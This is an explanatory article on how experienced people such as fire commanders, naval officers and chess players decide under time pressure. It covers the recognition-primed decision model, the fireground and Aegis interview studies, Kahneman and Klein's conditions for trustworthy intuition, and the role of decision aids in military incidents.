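# Human decision-making under time pressure in naturalistic and military settings

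## What kind of decisions these are, and how they are studied

Fire officers, ship's captains, air defence crews and army staffs often have to choose what to do before they know as much as they would like, because waiting would do harm. For example, early on 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was off the coast of Kuwait with other allied ships, including an American battleship. Its radar picked up a fast-moving contact leaving the shore 21 miles to the west. According to the official despatch in The Gazette, the British government's journal of record, the team in the ship's operations room took less than a minute to judge that the contact was a Silkworm anti-ship missile and fire the two missiles that destroyed it.

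The crew may not have felt that they were choosing, but they could have held fire, waited for a few more sweeps of the radar or asked another ship's crew what they saw. That made the moment a decision point, meaning a time when more than one course of action is open, whether or not the person notices.

Naturalistic decision-making (NDM) is the study of how experienced people make such choices in real work, under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Its founding book, *Decision Making in Action* (1993), by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, begins with a chapter by Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly that lists eight features of these settings. The problems are ill-structured, the surroundings are uncertain and changing, and the goals shift or compete. The results of each action affect the next choice. Time is short, the stakes are high, several people take part, and an organisation's rules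 and aims influence what they do. Few real cases show all eight features strongly; Gloucester's goal, for example, was clear.

### Time pressure, stress and uncertainty

Time pressure is the gap between the time a decision needs and the time available before delay causes harm. A deadline alone does not create it, because a minute is enough for a choice that takes ten seconds. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Managerial Decision Making*, Summers and Maule (2020) count both the shortage of time and the consequences of missing the deadline among the demands on a manager.

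Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, compare three models of how pressed for time a person feels. The models are based on a ratio, a difference and a relative difference, and the choice between them matters in ordinary cases. Someone who needs 90 seconds and has 60 is 30 seconds short, as is someone who needs ten minutes and has nine and a half, but the first person has two-thirds of the time required and the second has 95 per cent.

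Stress is the bodily and mental response to threat or overload, and it can occur with or without a deadline. Soldiers waiting out a bombardment are under great stress but may have no decisions to make. Researchers sometimes conflate stress with time pressure. For example, *How time pressure disrupts inhibitory control*, a 2026 psychology paper, defines time pressure as the strain people feel when they think time is too short.

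Time pressure is easily confused with stress because the two often rise and fall together. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, an experiment on clinical questions, participants reported 42% less stress when the researchers eased the time pressure from high to low. But in *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, a route-planning experiment, cutting the total time had no significant effect on reported stress, while messages telling people to hurry raised it.

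*Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026) reports a University of Melbourne experiment that helps separate the effects of stress from those of time pressure. The 42 participants did a mock job interview and an arithmetic test in front of stony-faced observers, and on another day did a version without the stressful parts. They also had to decide, 72 times and against a time limit, whether some combination of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Stress alone made little or no difference to the quality of their decisions, but it lowered quality by about five percentage points on the decisions where they ran out of time, which were about a third of the total. The researchers had not planned that comparison and did not control which decisions ran over, so the result needs repeating, but it is still a good reason to measure stress and time pressure separately.

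Uncertainty has many definitions, and the most useful one here comes from Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, who treat it as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action. From 102 people's reports of their own decisions they drew three kinds of doubt, each with a usual remedy:

- People who did not understand the situation mostly tried to find out more.
- People who understood it but lacked some of the facts mostly filled the gap with an assumption.
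- People who could not separate two equally good or bad options mostly weighed the pros and cons.

Some people also suppressed their doubts or prepared in advance for things to go wrong. Finding out more and weighing pros and cons both take time, so a short deadline rules out some of the usual ways of dealing with uncertainty. That may be why time pressure and uncertainty seem like one problem to the person facing them.

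### The standard model of choice

Before NDM, decision researchers mostly used one model of a good decision, called multiattribute utility analysis. The decision maker lists the options, decides which dimensions matter, gives each dimension a weight, and rates every option on every dimension. They then multiply each rating by its weight, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. For example, someone choosing a car can compare models this way on price, size and safety.

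Orasanu and Connolly apply the method to a fire. A commander arrives at a four-storey apartment building, sees through a basement window that the laundry chute is burning, and sends the crew to the lower floors to put the fire out from above with hoses. The standard model might support that order as follows, using invented weights and ratings out of ten.

| Option | Occupants' lives (weight 0.5) | Crew's safety (weight 0.3) | The building (weight 0.2) | Total |
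|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoses from above | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Room-by-room search | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Wait for a second unit | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.8 |

The total for the hoses is (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.2 × 8) = 7.7. The method is compensatory, meaning a high rating on one dimension can make up for a low one on another. For example, searching the rooms comes second even though it does nothing for the building.

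Smoke then pours from the eaves because the fire has climbed the chute to the top floor, and hoses on the lower floors will no longer stop it. If the ratings in the top row fall to 3, 4 and 3, its total drops to 3.3 and the search has the highest total, provided that nothing in the other rows has changed, which the commander would have to check. In Orasanu and Connolly's account, the commander does switch to a search and calls in a second unit, and everyone gets out, though the building is lost.

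Even this small table takes twelve judgements (nine ratings and three weights). Orasanu and Connolly's own version, with six possible actions and five dimensions, requires 35. At three seconds each, those 35 judgements take 105 seconds before any arithmetic, and a change in the fire can invalidate the answer at any point. Each extra option adds a full row of ratings, so a careful decision maker who considers more options needs more time.

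In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, a report for the US Army, the psychologist Gary Klein (1997) nevertheless recommends the model when people have ample time, lack experience, must justify the choice to others or settle a conflict between them, or need the best option rather than just a workable one. His example is the choice of a bullet for the Denver police, where officers and citizens wanted different things and there was no time pressure.

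### Why the Army paid for a different approach

Through the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to build training courses and decision aids on the standard model, and by Klein's account the results were very disappointing. The training often failed, and the aids were brittle and helped less as problems grew more complex, which was when people most needed them. In 1985 the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences (ARI) began to fund research on what experienced people did instead, including Klein's interviews with fire commanders. ARI then paid for a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, in September 1989, which more than 30 researchers and practitioners attended. The workshop led to the book *Decision Making in Action*. In *Professional Judgments and "Naturalistic Decision Making"*, Ross, Shafer and Klein (2006) date the start of NDM as a field to the book's publication.

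Klein had a stake in this history. Klein's company held ARI contracts and organised the workshop, and the 1997 report set out to show the Army the value of NDM. The report's judgement of the older research is therefore that of a competitor, though its concessions to the standard model make that judgement more credible.

The two traditions differ in whom they study and what they count as a good answer. Laboratory researchers have usually recruited novices, often students, and given them an unfamiliar task with stated goals, clear information and a correct solution. NDM researchers study experts in the work being studied. Because most of their problems have no agreed right answer, they use the experts' strategies as the standard, which makes it hard to detect when the experts are wrong.

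The best-known NDM method is an interview about a critical incident. The interviewer asks an experienced person to recall a hard case, finds the decision points in it, and asks at each one what the person noticed, what it meant and what else they might have done. These interviews reveal cues that an outsider would not think to test. They cannot establish that people reasoned the way they recall, and Klein grants that memory and introspection can distort their accounts. The interviews are also laborious, and interviewers need careful training.

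Michael Doherty, a laboratory psychologist whom the editors of *Decision Making in Action* invited to comment as an outsider, questions how accurately people can report their own reasoning. Researchers can ask people to judge dozens of cases, work out statistically how much each factor influenced them, and compare the results with the weights those people say they used. The two have repeatedly failed to match. Doherty's own later experiments suggest that people may know more about their judgements than they manage to express, but this is little help to an interviewer, who relies on what they say. A commander's report of having compared no options is evidence of what the choice felt like, but it is harder to tell whether the commander made a quick comparison without noticing.

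Observing decisions as they happen avoids relying on people's memory of them. A researcher in a command post can record who said what and when, but cannot see what anyone was thinking, and cannot rerun the same emergency with a different commander to learn whether another choice would have turned out better. In a simulator, many crews can face an identical engine failure, and the researcher can shorten the time available and score what follows. However, the participants know that nobody will die, and they probably expect something to go wrong, unlike on an ordinary working night.

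The best way to test a causal claim, such as that halving the time doubles the errors, is an experiment that assigns people to conditions at random. But laboratory results may not hold on the job. Orasanu and Connolly cite research by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges and parole officers recommended different sentences in a laboratory simulation than in the courtroom, because the simulation left out things that mattered in court. Orasanu and Connolly want researchers to go back and forth, testing field observations in the laboratory and then checking the results in the field.

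### Situation awareness, and where an aid can enter

Researchers in naturalistic decision-making study how people size up a situation more than how they compare options. They call the resulting understanding situation awareness. It consists of knowing what is present, what it means and what it is likely to do next. These three parts follow the levels that the engineer Mica Endsley set out in an influential 1995 paper, and a person can fail at one without failing at the others.

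In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthi movement in Yemen. Within about a minute, it fired on two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. One missile brought down its target after both crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Navy investigators concluded that the captain had low situation awareness and that the captain's team could not restore it. The ship had detected the jets, but the crew misunderstood what they were and therefore predicted an attack.

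Almost everything the captain knew about those aircraft had come through a machine. A decision aid is any system that gathers, displays or ranks information, or recommends actions, to help a person decide. Radar screens and AI models that draft battle plans are both decision aids. Such a system can contribute at several points in a decision.

| Where the aid enters | What the machine does | What it leaves to the person |
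|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collects signals, images or records | Making sense of them, and choosing |
| Display | Puts the information where a person can take it in | Judging what it means, and choosing |
| Ranking | Orders threats, diagnoses or options | Deciding whether to trust the order, and choosing |
| Recommendation | Proposes one answer or action | Accepting, checking or refusing it |
| Action with a human veto | Acts unless somebody stops it | Spotting a mistake in time |

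The problems investigators described on the Gettysburg were in systems that gather and display information, which can mislead a crew without recommending anything. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its own helicopter landed, and that the radar plane overhead was also having problems. The data link that shares aircraft positions among ships and jets had been dropping out. The system that tells friend from foe was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know it. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also blamed the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the information the ship's technology gave them.

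Further down the table, the person has less to do, which saves time, but they have also done less of the thinking that would expose an error. In the last row, the officer holds only a veto, so the machine acts if time runs out, whereas it does nothing if time runs out while an officer is still considering its recommendation.

Air Force Times reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon was putting billions of dollars into artificial intelligence, battlefield networks and autonomous systems so that commanders could decide faster and more accurately than an adversary. Those aims conflict for a person working alone with fixed evidence and skill, because deciding sooner means being wrong more often. A decision aid might ease the conflict by supplying better evidence sooner, or it might make some of the judgements itself, in which case the decision's accuracy depends partly on how good those judgements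 are and on whether anyone has time to check them. An evaluation of any aid used against a deadline therefore needs to establish whether it shortens people's decisions, improves them, or replaces part of them.

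## How experienced commanders choose by recognition

When Gary Klein's team began interviewing fire officers in 1985, they expected that a commander with only seconds to decide would narrow the possible actions to two and pick the better one. They thought this was a radical idea. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* reports that the first fire chief they met told them, "I don't make decisions." The chief claimed to be following procedure, but when Klein asked to see it, he learned that nobody had ever written it down.

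The team explained this with the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, in which a person recognises the kind of situation, takes the first action it suggests and, if time allows, checks that action by imagining it. One option is enough, so the person can skip the rating and weighing that make the standard model slow. However, they need to have seen enough similar situations and to recognise the current one correctly.

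### From cues to action

The process starts with cues, which at a fire include the colour and amount of smoke, the age and materials of the building, the wind, and how fast things are changing. The commander matches the pattern of cues to a prototype, a general memory of a type of situation. Officers who have fought hundreds of house fires seldom think of a particular one, because the separate memories have merged into a sense of what a house fire is like.

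Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, lists four things a person knows once they recognise a situation: which goals make sense, which cues matter, what to expect, and how people typically respond. One of Klein's examples comes from the Persian Gulf in 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war. An American cruiser with the Aegis air defence system was escorting an unarmed flagship when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began circling the end of their runway, coming nearer with each lap. The leading jet then locked its fire-control radar, which pilots use before firing a missile, onto one of the ships. This was a hostile act that would have justified shooting, but the captain decided that the pilots were only harassing the ships, and most of what the crew did next followed from that judgement.

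| What recognition supplies | On the cruiser |
|---|---|
| Goals | Avoid provoking the pilots, but keep the ship's defences ready |
| Cues to watch | The jets' range, height, speed, use of radar and replies to radio calls |
| Expectations | The jets will eventually leave, but a sudden turn away could mean that they have fired |
| Typical action | Send radio warnings and break the radar lock |

The captain also set a minimum distance at which the ship would prepare to engage the jets, in case the judgement was wrong. The pilots eventually flew off.

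Expectations help the commander notice a mistake. At a plastics factory, one officer aimed hoses at the apparent source of the smoke. Water hitting the heart of the fire should have turned the smoke whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It did not, so the officer concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

A failed expectation can be useful even when the commander cannot explain it. In one house fire, a captain led a crew through the front door and saw flames in a room beyond the living room. The crew sprayed them, but the flames kept shooting up. The room stayed unusually hot and was strangely quiet. The main fire was in the basement. The captain had no idea what was wrong, but told the crew to get out. The captain stayed behind because the others thought a colleague was missing, and jumped from a window as the floor of the next room collapsed.

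The captain attributed the order to a "sixth sense". Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, suggest that the captain had noticed that heat, noise and the effect of water did not go together as they do in an ordinary house fire. On this account, the captain could tell that the fire was no longer of a familiar kind without working out where it was. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from a story the captain told ten years after the event.

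If there is time, the commander tests the typical action by imagining how it would go, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the action works in the simulation, the commander carries it out. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the action, or reject it and turn to the next one that comes to mind.

In another incident from the 1988 study, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign at a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The officer in charge went through four ideas:

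1. The usual rescue harness fastens from the front, but the woman was face down. The officer imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. Fastening the harness from behind would have strained her back.
2. The usual second choice, a rescue strap, also fastens from the front and had the same problems.
3. The officer tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to talk the crew through.
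4. Firefighters wear a ladder belt to clip themselves to a ladder. It has one buckle and would fasten easily from behind, so the officer sent for one.

This took less than a minute, and the officer never compared one idea with another. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through hers, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have been better. The officer had used mental simulation to find the faults in the first two ideas but missed the fault in the fourth, and could not test the rope without having thought of it.

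A recognition-primed decision can take three forms, depending on what the person is unsure about:

- In a simple match, the situation is familiar and the person acts at once. For example, an officer at a house fire sent a hose in through the front door without considering the back, because water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house.
- In diagnosis, the person first has to work out what is happening. The cruiser's captain tried to imagine the F-4 pilots preparing an attack, and could not see why attackers would circle in plain view. The pilots also kept their radars on while flying away from the ship, although the Iranians had trouble maintaining those radars and usually used them as little as possible. Harassment explained all of this better.
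- In evaluation, the situation is clear but the action needs checking. An officer on the same cruiser thought of firing chaff, which distracts incoming missiles. The cruiser was between the jets and the flagship, so the officer realised that a missile drawn away from one ship might hit the other, and dropped the idea.

The model builds on an older idea of the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people in business usually settle for the first option that is good enough. Simon called this satisficing. Klein and colleagues point out that Simon did not explain how people find a workable option without generating many. They argue that recognising the situation brings a workable option to mind.

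They also considered simpler methods of comparison. In elimination by aspects, a person drops every option that fails on the most important feature, then every option that fails on the next, until one is left. This is faster than the standard model, but it still requires several options at the start, and the remaining option may be unacceptable on a feature the person never reached.

### The fireground study

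The evidence for the model came from interviews with 26 officers in seven fire departments. They averaged 23 years of firefighting, and each had at least 12. They described 32 incidents that had been unusual or hard to command: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. One fire, at an oil pumping station, was so large that the researchers counted it as three incidents.

Each interview took about two hours and followed the critical-incident method. The officer told the whole story without interruption, and the interviewers then built a timeline and asked about each decision point. The interviews yielded 156 decision points, about five per incident.

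The officers rarely saw these moments as decisions. When an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves. The researchers then classified how the officer had chosen.

| How the officer chose | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a prototype | 10 | 114 | 124 |
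| Matched it to one particular past case | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

The officers therefore chose by some kind of match at 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81%. The researchers had expected many comparisons with particular past cases, but found only three. In one of these, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen off a roof, and moved the onlookers back.

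Even when officers compared options, they usually considered only the obvious ones and chose on one or two grounds, such as safety or speed. For example, one officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. The officer could send the firefighter up what remained of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and chose the ladder because it was safer.

At 122 decision points (78%), the officers chose in under a minute. The table of decision times lists 132, which must be a misprint, because the rows would then add up to 166 instead of 156. The times are rough, since the researchers counted answers such as "immediately" as under a minute. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the times cover only the choice of action and leave out the time officers spent sizing up the situation, which was often the most important part of the decision.

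Experienced officers may decide quickly even without time pressure, so the researchers rated time pressure separately, on a four-point scale. They gave 39 decision points the highest rating, which meant that someone's life was in danger. The officers matched the situation to something familiar at 37 of these points, constructed a new option at two, and compared options at none. This matches the model's prediction, but the ratings depend on the researchers' judgement because they mostly inferred time pressure from the timeline.

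The chiefs at the pumping-station fire had never seen anything like it. In midwinter, an oil tank ruptured and caught fire, sending up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The site had no water and very little foam. The chiefs came with fire companies from six small towns, and one said "our heads were like stone." They spent two days trying to work out what to do, then took a third day off to plan. The fire took a week to contain, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought such fires before and saw at once what was needed.

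These officers compared or constructed options at 12 of their 22 decision points (55%), against 17 of 134 (13%) in the other incidents. The chiefs lacked relevant experience, had more time than usual, and made many of their decisions in groups, where people have to discuss options aloud. Each of these differences may have led them to deliberate more. The consultants' quick grasp of the problem supports inexperience as a cause, but one fire is not enough to determine how much each difference mattered.

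ShadowBox Training, which sells courses in the skills behind the model, plays down the decisions that did not fit it. The company reports that 117 of 134 decisions fit the model and says most of the others came from the pumping-station fire, but the 134 already excludes that fire. Across the whole study, 29 decisions did not fit, and 17 of them came from the other incidents, where the officers had far more relevant experience.

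### Recognition on Aegis cruisers

A similar study of naval officers suggests that the pattern extends beyond firefighting. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced people from Aegis cruisers about 14 real incidents, and found 183 decisions in them. More than half of the decisions (103) were about what was going on rather than what to do. When the officers chose an action, they generated 95% of the options by recognition, and they compared several options in only 5% of these decisions.

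Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, give a more detailed breakdown, which they credit to the same research. The officers assessed the situation by feature matching 87% of the time, comparing what they saw with things they had seen before. In another 12% of cases, they built a story to explain events that did not fit a familiar pattern, as the captain did with the F-4s. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising a tactic that applied, and the other 6% by working out a more general approach from past experience. The 94% and 95% figures are close, but the two papers describe the remainder differently, so it is hard to know how often the officers weighed one action against another.

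Most of the actions were less dramatic than firing a missile. According to Klein, the most common choices were about managing resources. Some missiles have batteries that run down soon after activation, so a captain who readies them too early may be unable to use them when they are needed. A captain can also send a friendly jet to identify an unknown aircraft by sight, but if the jet arrives late, it may get in the way of the ship's own missiles.

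Morrison and colleagues say that the naval officers chose tactics based on their rules of engagement, which set out when they may use force, whereas the fire chief's procedure existed only in the chief's head. A naval officer may therefore recognise the situation from experience and then find the response in standing orders. If so, some of the 94% is evidence of good preparation as much as of personal expertise.

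The Aegis study is not independent support for the model, because Klein helped write it up and the interviewers used a version of the fireground method. Simulator tests offer a useful check, because the researchers analysed what teams said as they worked. Morrison and colleagues report that these teams also relied mainly on feature matching, and then usually chose from a set of planned responses.

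The simulator also showed how recognition goes wrong. Some teams decided early on how threatening an aircraft was and kept to that view whatever they learned later. Others judged one aircraft by what they knew about another. The captain in the basement fire reconsidered when surprised, but these teams did not respond to evidence that should have surprised them. The model allows for reassessment, but people may not notice when they need it.

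If people decide mostly by understanding the situation, the most useful decision aid may be one that helps them understand it. In 1988, Klein and colleagues hypothesized that aids proposing options would either go unused or make decisions worse under time pressure, while aids that improved situation awareness would help. The Navy later built and tested displays based on the model.

### How far to trust the interviews

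Both interview studies depend on memory. Of the 32 incidents in the fireground study, 19 had happened within the previous year, but 11 were at least three years old. Klein and colleagues argue that people remember unusual events at work better than routine ones. That is probably true of the main events, but people may not remember, years later, whether they briefly thought of a second option.

Doherty's criticism of such reports suggests that memory is not their only problem. In another chapter of the 1993 book edited by Klein and colleagues, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen summarises experiments in which stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and physicians judged cases on paper. They named up to ten cues as relevant but usually relied on two or three. They were also inconsistent and disagreed with each other.

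Rasmussen thinks we can learn little about real work from these experiments. The experts in them label each case once, on paper. Doctors in a hospital look for the information they need to choose between a few possible actions, and they diagnose the same patient again each time the choice changes, for example from whether to admit the patient to whether to operate.

Rasmussen makes a similar point about US Navy electronics technicians, whom researchers in the 1960s called unsystematic because they made more checks than they needed. Those researchers judged the technicians by how few checks they made, while people who repair equipment usually care about how quickly they get it working again. This argument is a good defence of experts' competence, but it gives less reason to trust their explanations in interviews, because Rasmussen also argues that people can act sensibly without being able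 to explain how.

The fireground researchers had reason to doubt that officers were telling them what they wanted to hear. The researchers had expected officers to compare two options, but the officers firmly denied doing so. The interviewers asked first about rules, calculations and comparisons, and looked for other explanations only when they found none. The researchers also chose difficult incidents, which should have made deliberation look more common than it is.

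That last argument is weaker than it seems because many of the decision points were, by the researchers' own account, routine. The researchers also counted moments when only a novice would have considered another action. An experienced officer has no reason to deliberate at such moments, so including them raised the share of decisions attributed to recognition. If the researchers had counted only the moments when officers felt some doubt, the figure would probably have been lower than 81%.

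The study also had no formal check that two people would classify the same decision in the same way. Coding one incident took three to seven hours, so colleagues read and criticised each other's work instead. The lack of a formal check matters because some categories overlap. For example, the researchers began with a separate category for following a rule but ended up with nothing in it, partly because they had trouble telling a rule from a prototype.

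The most important gap is that nobody scored whether the decisions were right. The researchers wanted to know how officers chose, and they mention finding some errors of judgement. The officers' long service doesn't show that they chose well, since Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, acknowledge that years of experience and rank are not always good guides to performance. There was also no group of novices to compare with the officers. The interviews are therefore good evidence that experienced people often act without being aware of comparing options, but not that this produces better decisions. Klein and colleagues presented their data at the time as a source of hypotheses rather than firm support for the model.

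### How good the first idea is

According to Gary Klein's page *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most critical claim is that experienced people can come up with a plausible option as the first one they consider. If their first ideas were usually poor, acting on them would be dangerous, however natural it felt. This claim is easier to test than other parts of the model.

Chess is a convenient test of the model because strong players and computers can score each move. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) reports research of this kind. In Klein's 1993 account of the chess work, medium-ability players thought aloud as they looked at different positions, and the first moves they mentioned were far better than chance would produce. This supports the model, but chance is an easy standard to beat, since a player choosing at random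 would often make a terrible move.

In research on sport, Johnson and Raab (2003) proposed that experienced people do better when they think of only a few options and choose the first, because their best ideas tend to come first. They called this rule of thumb Take-the-First. Medvegy and colleagues (2022) found that 34 chess players, some of them grandmasters, also tended to think of their best moves first, with quality falling from the first idea to the second and from the second to the third.

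In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 generally weaker players. Each player saw four positions. They had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others, and then four minutes to think ahead and make a final choice. This time, the first moves were not significantly better than the later ones, and players kept their first move as their final choice only 37% of the time. Higher-rated players also listed more moves, although the researchers had predicted they would list fewer.

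Thinking for longer may also have helped. Experts gave an average rating of 2.32 to the moves that players chose in 15 seconds and 2.93 to those they chose with more time, although Raab and colleagues conclude that the intuitive choices were no worse than the deliberate ones. The players took part online and the experiment used only four positions, so the results are not conclusive. They do suggest that people below the highest levels of skill should not assume that their first idea is their best.

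In the RPD model, a commander's first idea only has to be good enough to act on, not the best. If the second and third ideas are no better than the first, stopping at one loses little and may save valuable time at a fire. But chess leaves out much of what makes a commander's job hard. Both players can see the whole board, while a fire officer may not know which floor is burning. In the basement fire, the captain's first action was a good one for the fire the crew could see, but it was useless against the fire beneath them.

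ShadowBox Training defends intuitive judgement more broadly against psychologists who study its errors. It argues that the mental shortcuts behind recognition look unreliable when novices use them in the laboratory, but work well for people with years of relevant experience. This is a fair criticism of some experiments, but the defence holds only where experience has taught people the right patterns, which depends on how regular their work is and what feedback they get.

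Klein still recommends the standard model of comparing options for some decisions, such as where to store nuclear waste. He also warns that a person who takes the first workable option may miss a much better one. But a pilot whose engine fails just as the aircraft is getting up to speed for take-off has no time to compare options and needs to know immediately whether to stop.

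## What makes fast expert judgement reliable, and how the skill is kept or lost

Recognition can only be as good as the patterns people have learned from experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when people learn the right ones. The two were unlikely co-authors, because the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition went wrong in predictable ways.

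Kahneman's doubts went back to the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He watched them in field tests, interviewed them, and felt sure he knew how each would do. Figures from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidates, an effect he called the illusion of validity.

### Two conditions for trusting a quick judgement

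Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but found that they mostly didn't. Both think of skilled intuition as recognition, which requires two things:

- The environment must offer valid cues, meaning that what a person can observe has a stable relationship with what happens next, or with how an action will turn out.
- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

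A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, so officers who have attended many fires can learn the signs. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock traders have less chance to learn such signs, because a stock's price already reflects any useful public information.

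Prompt feedback does not make judgement reliable if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. The predictions came true because the doctor was spreading the disease by not washing their hands between patients.

Cues can be valid even when the outcome is uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but skill still improves results over time. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as activities in which the best moves reliably improve the chance of success.

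They also agree that confidence is poor evidence of accuracy. A person with no relevant skill may still have an intuition, and it feels the same as a skilled one. Confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together, even if each piece is weak or several repeat the same fact. A better test is whether the environment is regular and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns.

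The reliability of an expert's fast judgement can vary between tasks within one job. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. It is a likely source of overconfidence, since people who are regularly right about one task may not notice when they have moved to one they are less skilled at.

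### Where the two still differed

Kahneman and Klein describe their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoys stories in which formal procedures fail. On the website Edge, Kahneman wrote that Klein was "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition" and disliked the word "bias".

Klein and Kahneman disagree about how often professionals have intuitions without the skill to back them up. Klein stresses that real experts can tell when a case is unfamiliar, and that engineers and weather forecasters often decline to judge matters outside their field. Kahneman is more worried about people such as intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term questions and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones.

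They also use different standards. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition judge professionals against the best possible use of the information rather than against other experts. By that standard, even the best officer in the fleet falls short if a simple formula does better.

Formulas often predict at least as well as people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical predictions beat human ones in 63 studies, did about as well in 65 and did worse in only eight. They agree that algorithms have the advantage when cues are weak, because algorithms apply them more consistently than people do, and when the environment is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

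But an algorithm of this kind needs many similar cases, a reliable measure of success, and conditions that will not soon change. Klein's side has a strong argument about war, because a new enemy or weapon can make old cases a poor guide. The same change can also make an officer's experience out of date, so the argument does not justify trusting intuition instead.

### Four military tasks

Kahneman and Klein's description of warfare as a high-validity activity is too broad to guide an officer because, as they note themselves, expertise is fractionated. The table applies their two conditions to four tasks. The entries are inferred from the nature of each task, and testing them would require records of how often officers were right.

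| Task | Are the cues stable? | Is there practice with prompt, clear feedback? | When to trust a quick judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying aircraft from a ship | Mostly, because speed, height and radio replies limit what an aircraft can be | Often for harmless traffic, rarely for attacks | When the aircraft is of a kind the crew meets often |
| Small-unit tactics | Partly, since terrain and weapon ranges are stable but enemy methods change | In exercises, yes; in combat, luck obscures the lesson | When the enemy fights as the unit has trained to expect |
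| Targeting from imagery | Yes for the type of vehicle or building, less so for who is inside | Good if someone later checks on the ground | For what an object is, more than for how people are using it |
| Judging an enemy's intent | Weakly, and less so the further ahead the judgement looks | Usually late, sparse and ambiguous | For the next few minutes at most |

A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, gives some support for the last two rows. Shanteau listed photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise, and intelligence analysts among those whose experienced members performed poorly. He also found that experts do better when the thing they are judging doesn't change, which favours people interpreting photographs over people assessing an enemy.

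Rare events weaken both conditions. A crew in a busy shipping lane may identify thousands of airliners without ever seeing an attack, so it gets almost no practice at recognising one. When attacks are rare, even a very accurate officer will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, and that the officer judges both hostile and harmless aircraft correctly 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 aircraft, the officer will probably spot the hostile one but will also flag about ten harmless ones, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real.

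Feedback on the alarms can be misleading too. If a ship warns an approaching aircraft and the aircraft turns away, the crew may believe they deterred an attack even if the pilot never intended one. A crew could have many such "successes" and learn nothing about how to tell threats from ordinary traffic.

In war, unlike in firefighting, an enemy can learn which cues officers rely on and fake them, for example by flying an attack aircraft along an airline route or parking decoy vehicles in the open. The more reliably officers respond to a pattern, the more an enemy gains by copying it. A well-planned deception also supplies consistent evidence, so officers can feel confident in a judgement that is wrong. As Klein's point about anomalies suggests, an experienced officer may notice a detail that the deceiver got wrong. This offers some protection, but only if the officer has enough time to think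 about it.

### Experienced and less experienced officers

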